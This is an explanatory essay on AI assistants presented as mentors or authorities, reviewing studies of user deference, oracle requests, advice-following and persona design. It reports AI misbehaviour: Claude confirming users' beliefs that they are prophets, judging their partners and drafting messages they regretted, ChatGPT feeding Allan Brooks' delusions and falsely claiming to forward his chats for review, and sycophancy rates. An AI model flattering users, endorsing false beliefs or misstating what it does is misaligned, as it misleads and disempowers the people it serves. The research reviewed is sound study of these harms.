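| Moderate | Regularly as a better judge than themselves | "You know better than me" |
| Severe | As a sovereign, parent or god | "I submit to your wisdom completely" |

A statement counts if it effectively places the AI above the user. Asking "what should I do?" twenty times or following every suggestion does not count unless the user also says that the AI's judgement is superior. The scale covers users who cast the assistant as a guide. In one example of the moderate level, a user compares the AI to a mentor and resolves to listen to it more. The signs of the severe level include the words "guide", "master" and "sovereign".

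The attachment scale covers only bonds between equals, so telling the AI that it is wise and knows best does not add to a user's attachment score. The team can therefore examine separately whether deference and closeness are associated with harm.

### Mentors, masters and prophets

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives Anthropic's rates as 1 in 3,900 for authority projection, 1 in 1,200 for attachment, and 1 in 300 for vulnerability, apparently counting only severe cases.

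The order changes when moderate cases are included. The team reports 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for action distortion, 7,883 for value judgment distortion and 7,200 for reality distortion. Claude wrote or decided something personal for a user more often than it encouraged a false belief, though the false beliefs were more often extreme.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

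Users who treated Claude as an authority most often cast it as an expert, mentor or adviser. They called it "Sensei", "Maestro" or "mentor" and asked it to direct their careers and relationships. Others called it "Master" or "guru", asked permission to eat or sleep, and described themselves as its servants or property. Some addressed it as a goddess or as "Daddy". Many who used titles such as "Sensei" still corrected Claude's errors or rejected some of its recommendations, so users can regularly defer to an assistant and still question what it tells them.

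The distortions of reality usually came from Claude endorsing something the user already believed, and much less often from Claude inventing false information. In one group of conversations, people said they were prophets, shamans or God, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "THIS IS REAL". In another, it told users that they had made revolutionary discoveries in physics or mathematics. These exchanges resemble the individual cases of delusion that psychiatrists have described, but they came from a random sample.

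Users who wanted a moral verdict generally asked for one directly, with questions like "am I wrong?" or "is this manipulation?" Claude called their partners narcissistic or toxic and told the users to leave, without first asking what they themselves considered acceptable. Users seldom objected. Conversations about reality tended to grow more extreme, while those about values mostly stayed at the same level, and users came back for another verdict on the same dispute.

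In the most detailed cases of action distortion, Claude wrote out full romantic messages, including emojis, and told users to wait three or four hours before sending them. Some users sent such messages and regretted it. One group of them wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

Anthropic later examined requests for personal guidance in a sample of 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. According to a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

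### Authority and signs of actual harm

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message they had sent. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations and action distortion in 0.018%. They found none for value judgments, where detection depended on the user recognising the problem and saying so in the same chat. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a decision a month later has little reason to tell Claude.

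Among conversations with at least moderate potential, these signs were more common when the amplifying factors were more severe, and they were most strongly associated with authority projection and attachment. This is the best evidence from ordinary use that treating an assistant as an authority goes together with harm, but there are several possible explanations in which deference doesn't cause the harm.

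Conversation length could explain part of the association. A user has more chances in a 200-exchange chat than in a short one to call Claude a mentor and to report regretting a message, and the team compared conversations only by how severe each factor was. The order of events could also be the reverse. For example, a user might become convinced of a conspiracy with Claude's help and then declare that Claude knows best. The same language model also judged both the authority and the harm from the same text, so a dramatic transcript may have raised both ratings.

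Classification errors matter more for rare events. The researchers checked the classifier against one person's ratings of 50 conversations. It gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That agreement is respectable, but the classifier rated 110,233 conversations after a first screening. If it wrongly gave 0.5% of them a severe rating for reality distortion, about 550 of the roughly 1,140 severe cases would be mistakes. A check of 50 conversations can't detect so low an error rate. The authority category did contain errors, because it included users who made Claude call *them* "Master".

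Anthropic was also studying its own product, and outsiders can't read the transcripts. The company has a commercial interest in low figures, which makes the unflattering findings somewhat more credible. The team published its classification instructions so that others could apply them to other assistants, whose users and conversational style may differ.

The study's most important limit for guide casting is that users chose the roles. A user who calls Claude "Sensei" may already have wanted someone to obey, so the study can't show what would happen if a company gave the same title to an assistant whose users had no such wish.

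Users liked many of the conversations that worried the researchers. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was also above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted on Claude's words and regretted it. Users evidently can't mark down an answer for misleading them while they still believe it. The ratings came only from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

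Such ratings matter because companies use human preferences to train assistants, often through a preference model, which predicts which reply people would favour. The team tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the replies that the model scored highest did not much change the share that were disempowering. The model was thus less favourable to disempowering replies than users' ratings would suggest, but it did little to discourage them.

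### Asking for a verdict without saying "Master"

Many people ask an assistant to decide things for them, though few explicitly call it their superior. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) say that users treat a language model as an oracle when they ask it to settle a subjective personal question. "Does this text mean that she is upset?" is an oracle request, whereas "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" leaves the interpretation to the user. Requests for a moral judgement, a decision or a message written from scratch also count as oracle requests.

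This is a much looser standard than authority projection. Someone who asks an assistant to plan their evening counts as using an oracle, even if they ignore the plan. The requests show who does the first round of thinking, but not whose judgement the user ends up following.

The researchers applied their classification to two public collections of conversations and to 140,834 messages that 52 Americans donated from their own accounts. In both public collections, more than 90% of requests about how to understand people or judge behaviour asked for a verdict. Requests about what to do or write were more evenly divided. Among the donors, the share of oracle requests rose steadily between December 2022 and August 2026.

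Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named the role in which they used AI most. As a group, they ranked decision-making fourth among their uses, but it was first. After seeing an analysis of their messages, 23 said they used AI more than they wanted, while 25 thought the amount was about right. One donor explained that they doubted themselves a lot and worried about saying the wrong thing. The donors were a narrow group, chosen because they already used chatbots for personal matters, and many who qualified did not finish the study.

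Cheng and colleagues tested whether people ask more of an AI than of a person by having 520 Americans discuss a decision they were unsure about. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while others believed the AI was another participant. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of the first group's messages and 11.1% of the second group's. The AI may have written differently when posing as a person, so participants' beliefs may not explain the whole gap.

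Before the conversation, participants who would talk to an acknowledged AI also described AI with a metaphor. Those whose metaphors were one standard deviation warmer had 55% higher odds of making at least one oracle request, so people who see AI as warm may be more willing to ask it for a verdict. In the earlier experiments with factual questions, describing an assistant as caring did not detectably make people follow it more, but following an assistant is different from being willing to consult it.

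The assistant's behaviour also affects how often people make oracle requests. The researchers reanalysed a three-week experiment in which 1,015 people talked to a chatbot that flattered them, challenged them or did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the one that did neither. Over the three weeks, users of the flattering chatbot increasingly asked it for interpretations of themselves and other people, while users of the challenging one increasingly asked it to judge right and wrong. People can come to treat a chatbot that disagrees with them as an authority too, perhaps because it always states a firm opinion.

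### Following advice in daily life

People who ask for a verdict may still ignore it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people representative of the British population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers later asked participants whether they had followed its advice.

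Two to three weeks after a single conversation with the chatbot, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed its advice, even though participants had been told to treat it with caution. In the hobby group, 59.5% said the same. The 16-point difference is a fairer measure of what was special about the personal conversations than the 75.6% alone. Part of that difference may reflect motivation, since someone with a bad back has more reason to do the recommended exercises than someone with a new idea for the garden has to try it.

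People did not seem to grow more cautious when more was at stake. A language model rated the stakes of the advice, and people followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. They followed advice least often for the most severe problems, but even then 62% said they had done what the AI recommended. The researchers did not assign problems or stakes at random. Only 0.09% of the AI's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter blocked harmful replies. People were therefore mostly relying on acceptable suggestions, and the experiment doesn't show how many would have followed bad ones.

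When GPT-4o had access to personal details, 77.7% of participants reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. This small difference comes from a randomized comparison, unlike the association with stakes. Talking about personal matters did not improve well-being over the following weeks any more than talking about hobbies did, and right after the conversation, people who had discussed personal matters felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies.

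All the figures on following advice are self-reports. Participants may have remembered following more advice than they did, or said yes because they thought the researchers wanted them to. They may also have counted things they would have done anyway. A tired person told by an AI to go to bed earlier, for example, may already have intended to.

### More trusted advisers, similar donations

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, measured an actual decision involving real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, if they won. Before choosing, some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no discussion. The researchers told everyone truthfully what kind of adviser they had.

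People rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, and as more rational and convincing. Their donations did not differ significantly.

| Adviser | Average donation | Conversations in which the adviser suggested an amount | Average suggestion | Advisers who affirmed the person's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 | 64% | £36.70 | 87% |
| Human | £28.30 | 33% | £35.90 | 47% |
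| None | £30.40 | | | |

The experiment does not rule out an effect on donations. People who talked to the AI gave £4.60 less on average than those who had no adviser, and the published test implies a 95% confidence interval from about £10 less to £1 more. An effect of several pounds would matter to a charity if millions of donors consulted an AI. The difference between the AI and human advisers was even smaller. Only 64% of people with a human adviser believed the adviser was human, but the donation results were the same among those who did.

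The AI's behavior explains much of the result. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested giving much less and usually endorsed whatever the person already had in mind. People rated advisers, human or AI, as less manipulative when the advice agreed with them, so an adviser can earn trust without changing anyone's mind.

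### How far the advice was from the plan

Rearranging the formula for weight on advice shows why these results need not conflict:

change in the decision = weight on advice × (advice − original plan)

Suppose a man plans to donate £25 and gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.75. If the AI suggests £25, he still gives £25. If it suggests £97, he gives £79. He defers equally in both cases, but an experimenter who looks only at the donation will see no influence in the first case and a great deal in the second.

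In the experiments that found clear changes of mind, the AI argued for a particular position. In the investment study described earlier, it argued for a ranking that the researchers had picked in advance, and in the flood study it argued against the experts. The adviser in the donation experiment was not told to argue for a position and mostly agreed with people, so similar donations are weak evidence that people resist an AI's authority. They are better evidence that an agreeable AI without such an instruction does not change a group's average donation much. Some people may have given more and others less, which would leave the average unchanged.

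Luettgau and colleagues did not record what people would have done without the conversation, so their result can't be placed on this scale. Someone who reports following advice may have changed their plans completely or done what they would have done anyway. They also used a questionnaire to count people who said they had acted on advice, whereas the other study used real money to test whether having an adviser changed the group's average.

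The transcripts of Claude's users include no such comparison. A woman who leaves her husband after Claude calls him a narcissist may have decided to leave before she opened the chat, and may have wanted an authority mainly to approve the decision. The messages that users regretted sending are stronger evidence of influence, because the senders said the messages went against their own intuition.

Even people who want a verdict do not accept every reason for it. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and others in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people chose among three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. The most common choice, at 40%, was an adviser that reasoned from the values they held most strongly but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed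 to favour. They apparently cared more about whether the adviser understood them than whether it agreed with them.

The same participants became warier as the AI's role grew. They declined all three advisers 12% of the time when they imagined consulting one about a new task, but 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf. The tasks were imaginary, and people may be less careful when they are tired or upset. Copying out a romantic message that Claude has written may feel like taking advice because the user presses the send button, even when every word and the decision to send it came from the AI.

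## What persona design can avoid, and what it can do instead

A company chooses its assistant's title, its tone and what it claims to know about users, though it can't decide how lonely those users are or how much they doubt themselves. The more users would lose from a change to the persona, the more evidence a designer needs before making it. A few bad cases are reason enough to drop a phrase that no user needs, but removing a friendly tone that many people like requires better evidence.

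### Six choices to reconsider

The evidence against titles that imply rank or wisdom, such as "master" or "sage", is weak. Sharma and colleagues found more signs of harm in conversations where users treated Claude as their superior, but those users had given Claude that role themselves. In experiments, titles and descriptions mostly changed people's ratings of the assistant and had little detectable effect on whether they followed its advice. A humble title may also discourage people from using a useful service. A company could name the app after its task, such as "Chemistry practice", so that students know what it is for without the name implying wisdom.

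There is better evidence against an assistant that claims to know users better than they know themselves, although it is indirect. In the investment experiment, people changed their ranking much more often when the AI tailored its arguments to their values and background, even though its own ranking was arbitrary. The experiment tested only the tailored arguments, not the claim to special insight. An assistant can still use what it knows about a user. When someone asks about a risky job offer, it can say that its advice depends on their having a mortgage, so that they can correct this if it is out of date.

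The evidence against telling users that they are chosen or destined for something consists of case reports and selected chat logs. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a man named Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands and that signals from his future self proved he could not die. One case can't show how often this happens, but the recommendation to avoid such claims is still strong because an assistant loses nothing useful by dropping them. It can instead encourage a student by pointing out that she has already passed two hard exams, which she knows to be true. Adler also reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so companies can probably detect messages like these.

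There is more evidence against having the assistant confirm a user's storyline without checking it. In the Claude conversations, distorted beliefs usually came from the assistant endorsing something the user already thought. It is less clear whether the story itself has an effect, since an agreeable assistant will also endorse a plan with no story attached. Either way, the assistant can examine the user's premise. If a user says that timid people object to every great plan, it can ask what the accountant objected to. It would be better to ask, before the accountant sees the plan, which objections would change the user's mind, because afterwards the user will be tempted to dismiss the one they have just heard.

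The evidence on warmth is mixed. In *The Decision to Verify*, people followed more of the warm chatbot's wrong answers but apparently more of its right ones too, and in the flood experiment warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive. This is too little evidence to justify a cold assistant, but enough to justify leaving praise like "Amazing question!" off a doubtful answer. A company should also measure how often its assistant is wrong before and after changing its tone, because training a model to sound warm can make it less accurate.

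The main evidence against role names that blur responsibility, such as "AI employee", comes from Wiles and colleagues' experiment, in which accuracy fell only among managers whose companies listed AI agents on a chart. The remedy is easy enough to adopt despite this limited evidence. A company can put the name of the person who must check a document next to the name of the AI that drafted it.

### A warning in every reply

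Many assistants display a general notice that they can make mistakes. In 2024, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested a more persistent version in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, in which a tutor chatbot ended each reply with a reminder to check its accuracy. The 199 participants were upper-year students taking an introductory database course at a Canadian university. They answered a one-mark question with several possible selections and could then revise their answer with help from the tutor. The tutor ran on GPT-4 and was instructed to guide students without giving direct solutions. Only some students, chosen at random, saw the reminders.

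The tutor was bad at this question. Students often asked whether a particular option was correct, and the model tended to agree, although "None of these" was also an option. On average, students lost 0.10 marks by revising their answers, while their confidence rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale. This gave the researchers an unintended test of overreliance.

Students who saw the reminders lost 0.05 marks on average, and the others lost 0.14. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Students with reminders also made slightly fewer changes to their answers (1.04 against 1.26), which could easily be due to chance. Bo and colleagues write in their discussion that disclaimers improved performance, a stronger claim than these figures support. The gap in marks is about 0.27 standard deviations, and an experiment would need roughly 215 students in each group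 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, but this one had about 100.

The reminders did lead students to write longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words compared with 22 in the other group, possibly because they explained their own thinking more. This is a promising sign of scrutiny, but students who write more are not necessarily checking more. Bo and colleagues also caution that the effect of disclaimers may wear off over time.

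The team tested another remedy in the same class by telling some students about the tutor before they used it. Some read its full instructions, some a short summary of its goals, and the rest an unrelated text. Reading about the tutor raised students' ratings of how helpful it would be by 0.36 points, compared with 0.03 for the unrelated text. After using the tutor, students who had read about it lowered their ratings by 1.28 points, while the others lowered theirs by 0.83. This resembles the contrast effect in the travel experiments, where a flattering description led to more disappointment. Neither text about the tutor detectably protected students' marks, but those who read the full instructions gained less confidence in their answers than those who read the unrelated text.

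Some students did not want to be responsible for checking at all. One wanted a guarantee that any mistakes in exams and assignments would be the tutor's fault. Others trusted the tutor because their instructor had approved it. A school that officially adopts an AI mentor may therefore weaken the mentor's warnings.

### Warnings that depend on the user's trust

A constant warning reaches people who already doubt the assistant as well as those who trust it too much. Srinivasan and Thomason tried adapting the assistant's behaviour to each person's trust in it. They recruited medical doctors, as well as people with university degrees to answer school science questions. Participants first answered each question alone, then saw the assistant's answer and its stated confidence, made a final choice and learned which answer was right. They then rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Groups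 of 20 doctors or 30 graduates used each version of the assistant.

When a person's trust was below 5, the assistant added three or four sentences supporting its answer. Underreliance at these moments fell by 13 to 31% across the three set-ups, and final decisions became 10 to 19% more accurate. When trust was above 8, the assistant gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong. Overreliance at these moments fell by 10 to 23%, and accuracy improved by 8 to 20%. The sum of both kinds of mistake fell by as much as 36%, which is more than overreliance fell in any set-up. In at least one set-up, then, people must also have rejected fewer right answers, which they would not have done if the reasons for doubt had only made them more suspicious.

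Showing the same explanations all the time worked less well. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate, perhaps because they saw too many misleading ones and stopped trusting them. In the set-up where the assistant was overconfident, people with high trust did worse when it constantly gave reasons for doubt than when it gave no reasons at all.

The team then replaced the simulated assistant with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, and gave it access to the trust ratings. Thirty people used a plain version and thirty used one that adapted to their trust.

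| User's trust | Measure | Plain assistant | Adapted assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or high | Final decisions that were right | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Low | Right answers rejected | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| High | Wrong answers followed | 56.4% | 42.4% |

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept an answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tested a simple one with the science questions. When trust was above 8, people saw the assistant's answer but had to wait 10 seconds before deciding. Overreliance fell and accuracy improved, even though the pause gave them no new information. A 10-second message that the AI was thinking, shown before its answer when trust was low, did not help. The supporting explanations in the earlier experiment also came with a 15-second wait, so part of their benefit may have come from the delay.

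A stricter kind of forcing makes people answer before they see the assistant's answer. Participants did this in both Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments and the first question of the database assignment. It was clearly not enough, since the graduates with high trust still switched to more than half of the plain Llama assistant's wrong answers. Neither team compared these participants with people who saw the assistant's answer first, so we can't tell from their results how much answering first helped.

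The adapted versions would be hard to use outside a laboratory. An assistant can't usually ask people to rate their trust after every reply, and users of a mentor app rarely learn immediately whether its advice was right. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from each person's history with the assistant, no method scored above 0.5 on F1, the measure that combines precision and recall, for detecting either high or low trust. A real assistant would therefore often warn or reassure the wrong people.

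The results also have a statistical weakness. The researchers assigned people to versions at random, but each version could change how much people trusted the assistant later, so the moments of high trust under one version may involve different people, or easier questions, than those under another. A company that could estimate trust would also be tempted to use only half of the method, reassuring doubtful customers and leaving trusting ones alone. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using such estimates to manipulate people and encourage designers to tell users about the estimates.

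Neither team tested whether its remedies counter the effects of casting an assistant as a guide. Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant was not cast as a mentor, and the database students all knew their chatbot as a tutor, so that study had no plain tool to compare it with.

### What the remedies cost

A warning can also make people reject good advice, and this does more harm as assistants improve. Suppose a warning lowers agreement with an assistant's wrong answers by 10 percentage points and with its right answers by 2. On 100 yes/no questions, of which the assistant gets 80 right, users gain 2 correct answers by catching errors and lose 1.6 by rejecting good advice. If the assistant gets 95 right, they gain only 0.5 and lose 1.9, so the same warning makes them worse off.

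This calculation weights all mistakes equally. But a patient who doubts a correct dose may only have to phone a pharmacist, while one who accepts a wrong dose could end up in hospital. If following a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the gain with the better assistant is worth 5 points and easily exceeds the loss. Warnings therefore make most sense next to doses, contracts and messages that the user can't take back. When warnings appear at the end of every reply, people mostly learn to ignore them.

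A ten-second pause on each of 30 questions adds five minutes, which is little for a doctor making 30 diagnoses but a lot for someone choosing films.

Users may also be less satisfied. In the database class, 45.7% of students said they were disappointed with the tutor and 41.7% were positive. Most of the 33 students who compared it with ChatGPT preferred ChatGPT, although the tutor also ran on an OpenAI model. But inaccurate answers were a major complaint, and the reminders made no detectable difference to ratings of trust or helpfulness. A more serious problem is that ratings may reward the wrong behaviour. Claude's users gave above-average approval to conversations that might have distorted their beliefs or decisions, so a company that relies on such ratings might remove a remedy that works.

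### What developers say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced on 29 October 2026 that it had reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

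*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The model may point out that a user could later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. By this standard, a mentor could raise considerations the user has overlooked but could not claim to know the user's true self or announce their calling.

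On flattery, OpenAI writes that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people most need its abilities. Newsroom America reports that, by default, users can ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because it thinks they want to hear it. OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style rules and now wants style to adapt to people's preferences. This leaves room for both gentle mentors and stern coaches, though some people may prefer a manner that makes them less careful. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI cut back instructions about kindness and loving humanity as if they were matters of style.

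OpenAI had already addressed dependence in 2025, when it stated in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that the model should "support and respect users' real-world relationships" and avoid affirming certain ungrounded beliefs. It also added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI defines emotional reliance as unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. This definition covers a teenager who gives up friends for a chatbot, but not someone with a full social life who feels nothing for ChatGPT and lets it make all their financial decisions, although that person may be overrelying on it more.

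How far a role-play persona can change the model's behaviour depends on which rules it can override. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the weakest rules are called guidelines, and users can override them without saying so. For example, someone who asks the model to "speak like a realistic pirate" overrides the guideline against swearing. In OpenAI's own consumer products, customisation may override only guidelines. OpenAI encourages but does not require other companies that build on its models to follow the same principle, though they must obey its usage policies. An outside developer selling an app called Mentor may therefore have more freedom than OpenAI allows itself. Mowshowitz reports that the section containing this principle did not change in October 2026.

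Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's published constitution for Claude with the Model Spec because the constitution emphasises character and virtue more than rules of action. A reviewer can check fairly easily whether a mentor persona broke a rule, but good character may be a better guide in situations the rules did not foresee.

These documents state aims that the models do not always meet. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Search Engine Journal reports that after the company changed ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, its own tests and reviews by clinicians found 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. This is a large improvement in the replies, but it does not show that users became less dependent.

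Anthropic's figures for Claude are less favorable. They include the high rates of sycophancy about relationships and spirituality that Willison quotes. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) also reports that the potential for disempowerment appears to be increasing. Anthropic and OpenAI measured different things in different conversations, so their figures can't show which company's assistant is safer.

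### The case for a guide

Without an AI mentor, many people would have no mentor at all. Suppose a student would get 60 of 100 questions right on her own, but copies every answer from a tutor that gets 80 right. She gains 20 points, even though she also copies the tutor's 20 mistakes. Angela, who consulted her chatbot about grief and an abusive manager after losing a parent, may have had nobody better to ask.

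Students don't learn anything by copying answers, but they can learn from tutoring. Bo and colleagues describe one-to-one teaching as the gold standard, which most schools can't provide because they have too few teachers. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4's explanations helped people learn, especially if they had attempted the problems first. This matters for persona design because a guide that answers immediately leaves students no chance to make the attempt that seems to make its explanation more useful.

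There is also some evidence that the role itself can motivate people. Khadpe and colleagues mention research in which mentor characters in teaching software did more for students' confidence than expert characters. A discouraged student may keep working with a mentor after giving up on a plain tool, in which case the persona helps her learn even if it doesn't improve the explanations.

The evidence for emotional support is weaker. Luettgau and colleagues found that talking to an AI about personal matters did no more for well-being than talking about hobbies. But the participants were a cross-section of the British public, so the average result could hide a benefit for people with nobody else to talk to.

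### A guide that steps back

An assistant could act much like a good human tutor, who asks what the pupil thinks, admits to being unsure, and eventually stops being needed. It would first ask for the user's answer and reasoning, then offer a hint. It would give a full explanation only after the user's second attempt, and would point out the part it was least sure of. Once the user had solved several problems without hints, it would stop offering them and only check finished work. Finally, it would leave the checking to the user.

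Researchers have tested parts of this design. The database tutor gave hints instead of solutions, but students who followed them still lost marks because hints can also be wrong. One student complained that the tutor kept repeating definitions. Its reminders about its limits may have reduced the harm, but the evidence is uncertain.

An honest guide also has to be clear about what it can do. When Allan Brooks wanted to report his conversations to OpenAI, ChatGPT told him it was passing them on to the company for review, which Adler describes as a false promise. A user who believes someone at the company is reviewing the conversations has less reason to look for help elsewhere.

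The assistant could also show users how often they ask it to decide things for them. Most of the people who donated their messages to Cheng and colleagues had misjudged what they mainly used AI for. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a way for people to reflect on how they use Claude. A summary of this kind might prompt people to make more decisions themselves, or it might not change what they do.

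None of these experiments tested a guide that withdraws as the user gains skill. To test one, a school could give all its students the same tutor for a term, except that for a randomly chosen half, the tutor would help less as they improved. The school would present the tutor to half of each group as a mentor and to the rest as a practice tool. The researchers would plant a few errors in the tutor's explanations, count how many the students caught, and set an exam without the tutor at the end. They would also need to record who stopped using the tutor, because the students who need it most may quit if it withdraws too early.

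A company that sells subscriptions has little incentive to run this trial, because it loses a customer when the guide succeeds in this way. Schools and employers have more reason to pay for the trial, because they benefit when students and staff can do the work themselves.
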